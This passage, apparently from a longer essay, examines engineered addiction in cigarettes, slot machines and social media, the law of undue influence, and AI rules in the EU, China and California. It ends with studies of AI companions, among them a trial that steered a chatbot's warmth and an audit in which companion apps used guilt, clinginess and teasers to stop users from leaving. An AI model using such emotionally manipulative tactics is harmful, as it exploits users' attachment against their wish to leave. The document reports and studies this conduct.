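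Uncertain rewards also have a stronger pull. Rats find a signal more attractive when food follows it half the time than when food always does. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* associates wanting with anticipating a reward and liking with evaluating the outcome. On that account, a gambler can feel a strong desire to win while the reels spin but little pleasure when they stop. A trial of relationship-seeking AI has since looked for a similar separation between wanting and liking in people who talk to chatbots.

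Other researchers still think that addiction is mainly caused by habit or by escape from distress, and some argue that addicts choose their drugs much as other people choose anything else. Robinson and Berridge grant that addicts can resist at times and respond to incentives. They compare an addict to a starving person, who might resist available food several times but probably not every time. In their view, such a compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it".

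Most people who try an addictive drug never become addicted. Even with heroin, only 25 to 40 per cent do, and many who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties. As with thought reform, though, a low success rate does not absolve the people responsible.

### Nicotine by design

The most detailed official account of engineered addiction is the nearly 1,700-page opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). The US government had sued the big cigarette companies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia for civil racketeering, which here meant organised fraud on the public. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against Philip Morris, Reynolds American, Lorillard and British American Tobacco, among others.

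She found that the companies knew nicotine was addictive, denied it in public and suppressed research that showed it. Her findings also cover the design of the cigarette. According to one heading, reprinted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, the companies had recognised for decades that their commercial success required controlling nicotine delivery "in order to create and sustain smokers' addiction". They had falsely denied that they could do this or were doing it.

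Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, including one about how they designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts that the corrections ran in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals. They describe how the companies used filters and paper that maximised the nicotine a smoker took in, added ammonia to make the smoke less harsh, and controlled the make-up of the tobacco blend.

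California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes Kessler's finding that tobacco companies misled people about low-tar and light brands to keep them from quitting. A worried smoker could switch brands and feel that he had done something for his health. The companies were working against their customers' existing wish to quit, so it is hard to argue that they were only giving people what they wanted.

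But Kessler held the companies liable for fraud, so she did not have to decide whether it is wrong to sell an addictive product to adults who know what it is. If the companies had told the truth on every packet, many people would still condemn them for adjusting the nicotine to keep smokers hooked. Others would say that informed adults may take the risk. Agreement that the companies did wrong is therefore widest where they lied, and it's less clear how many people would still agree if the companies had disclosed everything.

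### Slot machines and time on device

Casinos conceal much less than the tobacco companies did, since everyone knows that the house wins in the long run. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012), interviewing gamblers, designers and casino managers. Many of the heaviest players told her that they no longer played to win. They wanted to stay in what they called the "machine zone", a state in which they stopped noticing time, their worries and other people. One woman, whom Schüll calls Mollie, put her winnings straight back into the machine to keep playing.

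Designers were working towards the same state for their own reasons. The industry measures success partly by "time on device", or how long a customer stays at the machine. Makers replaced the lever with buttons, which made each game faster, and replaced coins with banknotes and credits, which gave players fewer reasons to pause. Machines with many betting lines pay out small amounts often. A player who stakes a hundred credits and gets thirty back has lost seventy, but the machine flashes and plays music as if they had won. Some machines also show near misses more often than ordinary mechanical reels would. Loyalty cards let a casino track each player's bets and offer a small treat when someone seems likely to leave after heavy losses.

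Many designers thought they were responding to what players liked, and players did prefer the machines that kept them in the zone. Schüll found no conspiracy to create addicts. She called the relationship "asymmetric collusion" because both sides wanted play to continue but only the industry made money from it. She met many of the gamblers through self-help groups, so her interviews show what the machines can do to people in serious trouble, but not how common such trouble is.

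Slot machines weaken two explanations of why people condemn engineered addiction: that the company lied, and that it intended to addict people. Nobody needed to lie to Mollie on the scale of the tobacco companies, and the designers may never have thought of her as an addict. They measured how long people played, changed whatever shortened it, and kept what worked. By repeating that procedure, a company can build something that people struggle to leave, even if it has no theory of addiction.

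### Social media in court

Social media companies can follow the same procedure with much better data. In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, Isola (2026) compares their feeds to slot machines, because a user who keeps scrolling doesn't know when the next like or interesting video will appear. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the places where someone might stop, and notifications bring people back. Algorithms also use the data to pick whatever is most likely to hold each user's attention.

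The first US case to go to trial in the litigation over addictive design ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram, had designed their platforms negligently and had not adequately warned users of the risks. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors were not unanimous. They awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta.

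The verdict is narrower than many headlines suggested. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that Kaley's lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The jurors also had to ignore the content she had seen, because US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They were judging the feed's design, much as Schüll studied the design of slot machines. In June, the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

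In a separate case in New Mexico, jurors ordered Meta in March to pay $375 million after finding that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps. In August, a judge added $567 million, mostly for treating young people, and ordered changes including new information screens and better checks on users' ages. WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal.

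Also in August, Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers, and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. Jury selection for the second Los Angeles case began in late October, and Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs by the end of that week. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that this left Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant expected to face the jury. The settlements spared Meta further verdicts. The companies still deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

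The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found under the Act that TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay put users into an "autopilot mode" that could lead to compulsive use. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook.

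The Commission's third preliminary finding on design, in November, concerned how TikTok's "For You" feed can draw people into a stream of videos about sadness or body image. The feed gave more weight to how long people watched than to what they said they wanted to see less of, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. Viewing time measures what holds someone's attention, which can differ from what they would choose on reflection. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos. By early November, the Commission had not made any of these findings final. If it confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

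### Whether heavy use is an addiction

At the Los Angeles trial, the companies disputed the science of "social media addiction" and blamed Kaley's troubles on her home life. Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos, the part of the site with infinite scroll.

The official diagnostic manuals partly support the companies. American psychiatrists list gambling disorder among the addictions, and the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, but neither has a diagnosis for social media addiction. Robinson and Berridge report brain studies of compulsive gambling, binge eating and pornography use, but none of scrolling. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed American Instagram users in 2025 and found that about 18 per cent thought they were at least somewhat addicted, while only about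 2 per cent had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. Their results suggest that many people call a strong habit an addiction.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment published in 2022 by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. They paid some American smartphone users to spend less time on social media, and those users still spent less time on it after the payments stopped. They let other participants set limits on their own future use, which reduced it substantially. People who already used an app exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a limit. The economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of social media use.

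Such problems fall well short of clinical addiction, since plenty of people eat more crisps than they mean to without being addicted. People may also stay on a platform they dislike for social reasons. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that many American students would have paid for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok or Instagram, but would have wanted payment to leave on their own. They seem to have stayed more from fear of missing out than from craving.

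Social media is therefore a contested case. There is good evidence that its design keeps many people scrolling longer than they would like, but much less evidence that it addicts most of them the way cigarettes addict smokers.

### What the agreement rests on

Engineered addiction always distorts motivation, and in severe cases it can damage values too. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't still values his health. On Kanwal and Tran's account, the craving belongs to the layer of short-term wants, and the deeper layers may be untouched. That is probably right about many smokers. But a gambler who has given up friends, savings and evenings with her children for a machine may gradually come to care less about what she gave up.

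The maker knew what the product did and profited from it, which helps to decide whom to blame but may not explain why people condemn it. The damage can happen without that knowledge or profit, as it did with the Parkinson's patients. Their doctors did not want them to gamble and gained nothing when they did, and nobody would accuse the doctors of corrupting them. Yet a patient who loses his house at a casino has suffered much the same damage as Mollie.

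Loss of control can't fully explain why addiction counts as corruption, because hunger also takes over a starving person's choices and no one calls that corruption. Harm must also be part of the explanation. Many coffee drinkers get headaches when they stop and would hate to give up their morning cup, but most people don't mind, because coffee does little harm to anything they care about. Harm alone isn't enough either, since mountaineers accept serious risks for something they love, and their friends may admire them for it.

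Unlike mountaineers, most smokers regret taking up their pursuit. In a 2004 study by Geoffrey Fong and colleagues, about nine in ten smokers surveyed in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia said they would not have started if they had their lives over again. Robinson and Berridge likewise write that addicts' intense urges often persist "despite a sincere desire to quit". So an observer who condemns cigarettes is applying a standard that most smokers already share.

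Ruth's case is difficult because she is glad of her change, while the ordinary addict doesn't endorse his craving, though the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a willing addict who does. If people condemn engineered addiction mainly because addicts regret it, their agreement about addiction doesn't cover Ruth's case.

Regret often takes years to arrive, however, and Ruth has had only a year. Many smokers start as teenagers, and a seventeen-year-old who smokes a packet a day may be perfectly content. If he first wishes at forty that he had never started, his regret is better understood as noticing damage that was already under way, so his earlier contentment was poor evidence that he was unharmed.

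Engineered addiction involves no coercion and usually no isolation, but it largely bypasses the person's reasons, profits the maker and makes stopping harder as use continues. Tobacco companies also concealed what they knew, while casinos concealed much less. Most smokers eventually recognise, by their own standards, that smoking harms them, so this agreed case of corruption combines gradual, consented change with later regret.

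## Undue influence in law, and the new rules on AI

Ruth regrets nothing, so a judgment that rests on the smoker's regret doesn't settle her case. English judges have long dealt with cases more like hers, in which an adult willingly gives property to someone she trusts and is content with the gift for years. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a gift or contract if one person had an improper hold over another, even without threats. The doctrine concerns transactions rather than values, but judges applying it have had to decide when willing agreement is enough and whether later acceptance makes up for a doubtful start.

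### Miss Allcard and the Sisters of the Poor

In 1867 Miss Allcard, a single woman of 27, asked an Anglican clergyman, the Reverend Mr Nihill, for spiritual guidance. He introduced her to Miss Skinner, the lady superior of a Protestant order called the Sisters of the Poor. Miss Allcard became an associate of the order in 1868 and a full member in 1871, taking vows of poverty, chastity and obedience. The rules required sisters to treat the superior's voice as the voice of God, and to get her permission before seeking advice from outsiders.

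A sister could choose who received her property, but she could not keep it. According to an 1887 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, she had to sign it away in writing, "of her own free will", and offer the deed on the altar when she received her habit. Three days after her admission, Miss Allcard made a will leaving everything to Miss Skinner. In 1872 and 1874 she handed over railway stock she had received, and in total she gave the order several thousand pounds.

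She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic. She soon revoked the will but did not ask for her money back. The Spectator reported that her first Catholic director had talked her out of asking. By the time she sued in 1885, the order had spent most of the money on its charitable work. On appeal she claimed only the stock that Miss Skinner still held.

Mr Justice Kekewich tried the case in January 1887 and found for the sisterhood. The evidence showed that Miss Allcard was unusually intelligent, had known exactly what she was doing, and had signed cheques for years to put her gift into effect. He concluded that she had been a free agent. A defender of Ruth's assistant could say much the same about Ruth.

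The Court of Appeal gave judgment that July, and all three judges thought the gift had been open to challenge. Lord Justice Cotton explained that a court can set a gift aside if the recipient used influence to extract it, because nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. It can also set a gift aside if the relationship gave the recipient strong influence over the giver, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. It does this as a matter of public policy, to stop people from abusing such relationships. In such cases, the court presumes that influence produced the gift unless the recipient shows that the giver acted freely.

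Lord Justice Lindley added that the size of the gift matters. A priest does not have to justify a small present from a parishioner, but a recipient does have to justify a gift so large that friendship, charity and other ordinary motives cannot reasonably explain it.

Lindley did not think that Miss Skinner had behaved badly. He thought the only pressure on Miss Allcard came from her training, her vows and the rules she had accepted. But the judges were troubled that those rules cut her off from independent advice when she was giving away everything she had. *The Spectator* reprinted Lindley's account of the principle in *Enthusiasm and Its Responsibilities*. He said that the law exists to save people "from being victimised by other people", not from their own folly.

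Miss Allcard still lost. A gift made under undue influence is voidable, so it stands until the giver takes steps to undo it, and Lindley and Lord Justice Bowen held that she had waited too long. The Law Reports' *Allcard v. Skinner* lists the grounds as laches (unreasonable delay in bringing a claim) and acquiescence (accepting a state of affairs that one could have challenged).

Lindley stressed that the case depended on more than the passing of time. After 1879 Miss Allcard no longer had to obey the superior. She had advisers, including a solicitor, and had thought about the money and decided to leave it where it was. She hadn't known her exact legal rights, but that made no difference because she had known enough to ask about them and chose not to. All three judges agreed about the influence, but they divided two to one over what her later conduct proved. Cotton, who dissented, would have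 returned the remaining stock to her.

The majority gave weight to her acceptance because it came after the influence had ended. If she had written to Miss Skinner from the convent in 1875 that she was glad to be poor, the letter would have proved little, since a sister under obedience might have written it regardless of what she thought. Her Catholic director's advice complicates this reasoning, because she had left one spiritual authority for another, and the new one told her to let the matter drop.

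### What independent advice can and cannot do

A recipient can often defend a gift by showing that the giver took independent advice first. In 2001 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reviewed the doctrine of undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* and explained how far such advice supports that defense. The eight joined appeals mostly concerned wives who had agreed that a bank could take the family home if their husbands' business debts went unpaid. Many of these women trusted their husbands with money and signed what they were given.

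Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, described undue influence as either open pressure, such as unlawful threats, or unfair advantage taken of someone's trust or dependence. A claimant has to show that she relied on the other person to manage her affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. If the other side has no good answer, the court will usually infer undue influence. For some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client but not marriage, the law assumes that one party has influence over the other.

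Lord Nicholls also observed that a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone else's influence, so proof that they were advised does not necessarily make it valid. Under the practical rules that followed, though, a bank need only take reasonable steps to see that the wife understands the risk, normally by getting a solicitor to confirm that he has explained it to her without her husband present. Estates Gazette explains that the solicitor doesn't ordinarily have to satisfy himself that she is free from undue influence or that the deal is sensible, and cites a judge's remark from 1911 that "independent and competent advice does not mean independent and competent approval". Lord Nicholls made an exception for a wife who is obviously being badly wronged, and said the solicitor should then refuse to act.

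The Supreme Court widened this protection in June 2025, in Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank. A bank must now also take these steps when a couple borrows jointly, if more than a trivial part of the loan goes to pay one partner's debts (Hill, 2025, *Undue Influence*).

Lawyers still argue about what the doctrine is for. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in the 1990s that it protects people whose dependence on someone has left them unable to judge freely, whether or not that person behaved badly. Lord Nicholls put more weight on the stronger party's abuse of the relationship. The disagreement matters for AI because a chatbot could make someone excessively dependent even if no one at the company meant to exploit them.

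No court has tried to define undue influence exhaustively. In *Etridge*, Lord Clyde described it as "more easily recognised when found than exhaustively analysed in the abstract". Judges have therefore compared each new relationship with earlier ones, much as Jonsen's casuist does.

Ruth trusts her assistant with questions she might once have taken to a priest. If she had left its maker her house, a judge would probably want to know how that came about, however satisfied she said she was. But she has given the company nothing except perhaps a subscription fee, so it has no large gift to explain and a court has no transaction to cancel. No rule stops her from talking to her sister, either.

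Ruth's satisfaction with her new values would also carry less weight than Miss Allcard's silence did, because Ruth still talks to the assistant every day. She would be most like Miss Allcard if she gave up the app, spent a few years among people who disagreed with it, and still decided to keep her new priorities.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI systems that influence people without force. The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices, and Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

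Using such a technique is prohibited only if it has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission understands these conditions, though Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, notes that the guidelines are not binding. Under the guidelines, the ban can cover a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because its training rewards it for winning people's approval, even if nobody at the company wanted that. This is broader than the word "purposefully" suggests. The law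 firm Freshfields points out that the ban can also apply before any damage occurs, because it is enough if the effects are "likely" or the system is "capable" of producing them.

The ban can also cover slow effects. Recital 29 of the Act, which explains the article's purpose, mentions "harms that may be accumulated over time", and under the guidelines, cumulative effects are one sign that harm is significant. The recital also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so a user's awareness doesn't automatically excuse the influence. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses human-like emotional cues to make users attached and encourages something like addiction. The possible results include suicidal behaviour.

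Article 5 might well apply if Ruth's assistant had learned to flatter her because flattery kept her talking, and over a year had talked her out of every friendship until she became seriously depressed. This is so even though each conversation would have had little effect and she would have agreed to all of them. Her actual assistant is patient and asks sensible questions, which looks like the lawful persuasion that the guidelines allow. The harms that count are mainly damage to health or finances, and Ruth has suffered neither. A change of values that the user welcomes and that causes no such harm therefore falls outside the ban.

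### Behaviour or preferences

While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that it should expressly forbid systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences as well as their behaviour. They were commenting on the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which referred only to behaviour, as does the final text.

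The argument starts from the way many AI systems learn. A recommendation system works out what someone likes from what he clicks on, then changes what it shows him. The new selection changes what he does, which in turn changes what he likes, so the system alters the preferences it is learning. It may also have an incentive to change them, since a user with more predictable tastes is easier to serve.

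They then argue that an AI system might distort someone's preferences now, with no visible effect on his behaviour, and he might act on them harmfully much later. A regulator who looks only at behaviour sees nothing wrong at first. By the time the behaviour changes, it may look like a natural result of his character, and it is hard to trace back to the system. Ruth's year fits this pattern better than it fits the Act. If her priorities shifted in March and she let her council seat lapse in November, the assistant could have influenced that decision without mentioning the council.

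*Strengthening the EU AI Act* also recommends a broader definition of subliminal techniques, taken from other researchers. It includes influence that affects how a person forms values in ways she is unlikely to notice. This definition comes closer to Ruth's case than anything in Article 5. She knows she is talking to an AI system and can read every word, but she may have no idea how much its repeated remarks about looking after herself have influenced her.

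There are nevertheless good reasons for the narrower test. An investigator can find out whether a man emptied his savings account, and perhaps whether an AI system led him to do it. But she can learn about his preferences only from what he says or does, and both may have changed for many other reasons. Companies face fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, so they are entitled to know in advance what the law prohibits.

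The broader test could also cover too much. Franklin and colleagues count as a preference any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. A music service that gets someone to like jazz changes a preference in this sense, and so does a good cookery teacher. The word "distort" is supposed to exclude such cases, but a regulator can't call a preference distorted without some idea of what it ought to have been. Most people would rather not have an official make that judgment about, for example, how much Ruth should care about her father.

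These objections are strong against a general ban on changing preferences, but weaker against a rule modelled on undue influence, which lets judges act without knowing what the giver's preferences ought to have been. The Court of Appeal looked at the relationship, Miss Allcard's access to advice and what the order received, and expected the order to explain its conduct, without asking how devout she should have been. A law could likewise require a company to justify its conduct when its product has won a user's trust and discourages her from consulting other people, and the company profits from the change in her. None of the AI rules discussed here works quite like that, and Ruth's assistant might pass such a test.

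### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's government regulates emotional relationships with AI as well as harmful decisions. Its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to offer sustained emotional interaction. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies drew up the rules amid worries about young people in particular. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20 per cent said that they wanted to chat only with AI.

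Article 8 contains the central prohibition. In the English wording in CNA's *'Like my lover'*, it forbids providers to "excessively cater to users", make them emotionally dependent or addicted, and harm their relationships with real people. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the complete rules, presents these as connected parts of one offence, so excessive catering apparently breaks the rule only if it also makes users dependent and harms their relationships. Article 8 also forbids providers from psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful interests, which is close to the European ban.

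Article 10 bars companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or lead them into dependence. Other provisions are meant to restore the stopping points that casinos and social media companies removed. The service must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of dependence, it must display a prominent notice that an AI system produced the conversation. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

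The rules make no exception for users who are happy with the relationship. Just before they took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent suspended the custom companion features of their chatbots. CNA quotes distraught users, including one who called an AI lover "my spiritual pillar". The companies themselves chose to withdraw the features from adults. The rules ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, and Article 6 even encourages companionship services for old people. The users' attachment gave them no way to keep the relationship, though an English court might have treated that attachment as acceptance of it.

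Ruth's position under the Chinese rules is uncertain. They exempt work assistants only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction, and hers began with letters to clients and moved on to her father. If the assistant had made her dependent by always taking her side, the strain between the sisters could count against it, whereas European law would probably not treat that strain as significant harm. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, say that the rules need better definitions and that regulators should consider a user's mental state when deciding who needs special protection. An isolated woman of forty may be more easily swayed than a sociable one of seventy.

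The penalties are light by European standards. Where no other law sets a punishment, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or less than $30,000, and it applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. Authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would hurt a large company far more than the fine.

The rules also illustrate the danger of letting a state supervise what people come to care about. Stopping companies from making users dependent may protect users' freedom to form their own values. But the rules also forbid content that goes against "core socialist values" and require companies to use training data that conforms to those values. Someone could support the two-hour reminder and the easy exit and still object to these requirements.

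### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, places almost no limits on how chatbots influence adults' values and attachments. It applies to chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

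An earlier version of the bill went further and would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators were targeting the unpredictable rewards that make slot machines so hard to leave. The restriction would have protected adults who had never complained, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

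In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares the Chinese draft with laws in California and New York. Xin argues that American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool and leave users to decide how intimate to become with it and to live with the results, intervening only to prevent extremes such as suicide. Chinese regulators, in Xin's account, see users as vulnerable and their relationships as something for society to protect. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since California's protections for minors don't depend on a crisis, but it describes the treatment of adults well. Ruth is an adult who knows that she is talking to an AI system and is in no danger, so SB 243 would do nothing for her or her sister.

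In Miss Allcard's case, nobody used force or hid the rules from her, and the influence worked through her sincere religious convictions. But the order gained her property and kept her from seeking outside advice, and although she could leave, her vows made it hard to refuse while she stayed. People with very different moral views can agree that a gift made in those conditions is suspect without agreeing that the convent corrupted her values. After she left, she let the gift stand for years.

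## AI companions and the growth of attachment

Miss Allcard gave her property to people she lived with and believed in, but companies now sell relationships with software. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for friendship, romance or emotional support, and Replika and Character.AI are among the best-known examples. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of those had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and Ruth would probably have been among them.

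A person can become attached to a chatbot without her values changing. But attachment gives the other party influence, as it gave Miss Skinner over Miss Allcard, and what a person is attached to can gradually displace other things she cares about. It therefore matters whether a chatbot can produce attachment, and whether that attachment follows the pattern of addiction, in which a person wants something more but enjoys it less.

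### Setting the dose of warmth

The survey was the first stage of an experiment by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while changing as little else as possible. They defined relationship-seeking to include jokes, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, and remarks suggesting that the chatbot is personally invested in the user.

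The researchers used a steering vector to make the chatbot warmer or colder, because users can often talk a chatbot out of written instructions. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a single list of numbers, *v*, on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Adding *v* to the activations at one layer made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. During a conversation, they added λ*v* to that layer's activations, where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaved normally. The trials used five doses, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

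In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of these doses. They also assigned half the participants to talk about personal and emotional matters and half to debate British policy, and gave half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in the spring of 2025. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

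To measure liking, the researchers asked participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. As a proxy for wanting, they measured "separation distress" by asking every week how far participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". At the end, they also asked how likely participants were to seek AI companionship in future, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once.

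### Less liking, more attachment

At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones better. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

By contrast, attachment grew over the month. Separation distress was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster. People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in AI companionship afterwards, while a single session with one had no detectable effect a month later. Users of warm versions felt better understood than users of cold ones, but that feeling declined over the four weeks while their sadness at parting increased.

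In the month-long trial, 44 per cent of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and the strongest dose put people off. This is only partly reassuring, because commercial systems are close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

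Four weeks of warm conversations produced no measurable benefit to psychosocial health, which the researchers assessed with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The conversations did lift people's mood for a while, but this effect shrank over the month. People who talked about their emotions ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that this difference arose because the policy debates helped a little, rather than because the emotional conversations did harm.

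These results come from comparing warm chatbots with cold ones. They indicate that warmth had no added health benefit over a month, but they don't show that talking to AI is useless.

### What the 23 per cent means

Most people's liking and wanting moved together over the month. But 23 per cent liked the chatbot less over time and were sadder to part from it, a pattern the researchers called signals of dependency formation.

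That figure covers everyone in the month-long trial, including people with cold chatbots. To isolate the effect of warmth, the researchers calculated how many people would have to use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for one more person to show the pattern, and got 23. The number fell to 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one. These numbers and the odds ratios imply that roughly 25 per cent of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, against 21 per cent with cold ones. For the second comparison, the rates are about 27 and 18 per cent. So most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have done so whatever the chatbot's manner.

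The classification is also loose. It depends on the direction in which a person's ratings moved, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness are enough to meet it. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People are often sadder on the last day of a summer course than in the middle of it without being considered dependent on the course.

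People can be sad to part with a chatbot without craving it. Signs of craving would include seeking it out on their own or using it for longer than they intended. The participants were paid to attend every weekday, so their attendance couldn't show whether they would have done either.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge two differences from addiction. Their largest dose provoked resistance, whereas a larger dose of an addictive substance usually deepens dependence. The trial also found no clear harm, whereas people with severe addictions keep going despite harm. They think displacement may be a better description, with time spent on AI crowding out healthier activities, although people with warm chatbots reported no measurable loss of social connection. They also warn that a sample of the general population provides little evidence about the most vulnerable users.

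The trial did change some of participants' beliefs. Those with warm chatbots moved 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. They also became more inclined to say that AI seems conscious (by 11 points) and that it really is conscious (by 5), though most still thought it wasn't. These are beliefs about what AI is, and someone could adopt them without her values changing.

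The published results do not cover lasting values. Participants discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot each week, as well as whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the researchers are reporting those results separately. There is no evidence yet from these trials that a month of warm conversation makes a person care less about her father.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

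Unlike the Oxford chatbot, companion apps make money from subscriptions, extra features and advertising, so the companies behind them have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user and, after four exchanges, send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers then classified the companion's reply, repeating the test 200 times for each app.

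In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The figure ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, with Talkie, Replika and Character.AI in between. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it tempted the user with a selfie or a piece of news, or implied that it would suffer alone. In a few, it described grabbing the user by the arm. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, used these tactics. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and aims to improve mental health.

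The audit doesn't show that any company wrote such lines on purpose. A model trained on romantic fiction could produce them without being told to. But as with slot machines, intent may matter less than whether the replies keep people from leaving.

Researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent between three and four more messages. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the plain farewell did.

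People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Hints that there was more to hear made them curious, and clingy or controlling replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it. One participant, whose companion had just grabbed them by the arm, suggested meeting again "after 8:00 pm EST".

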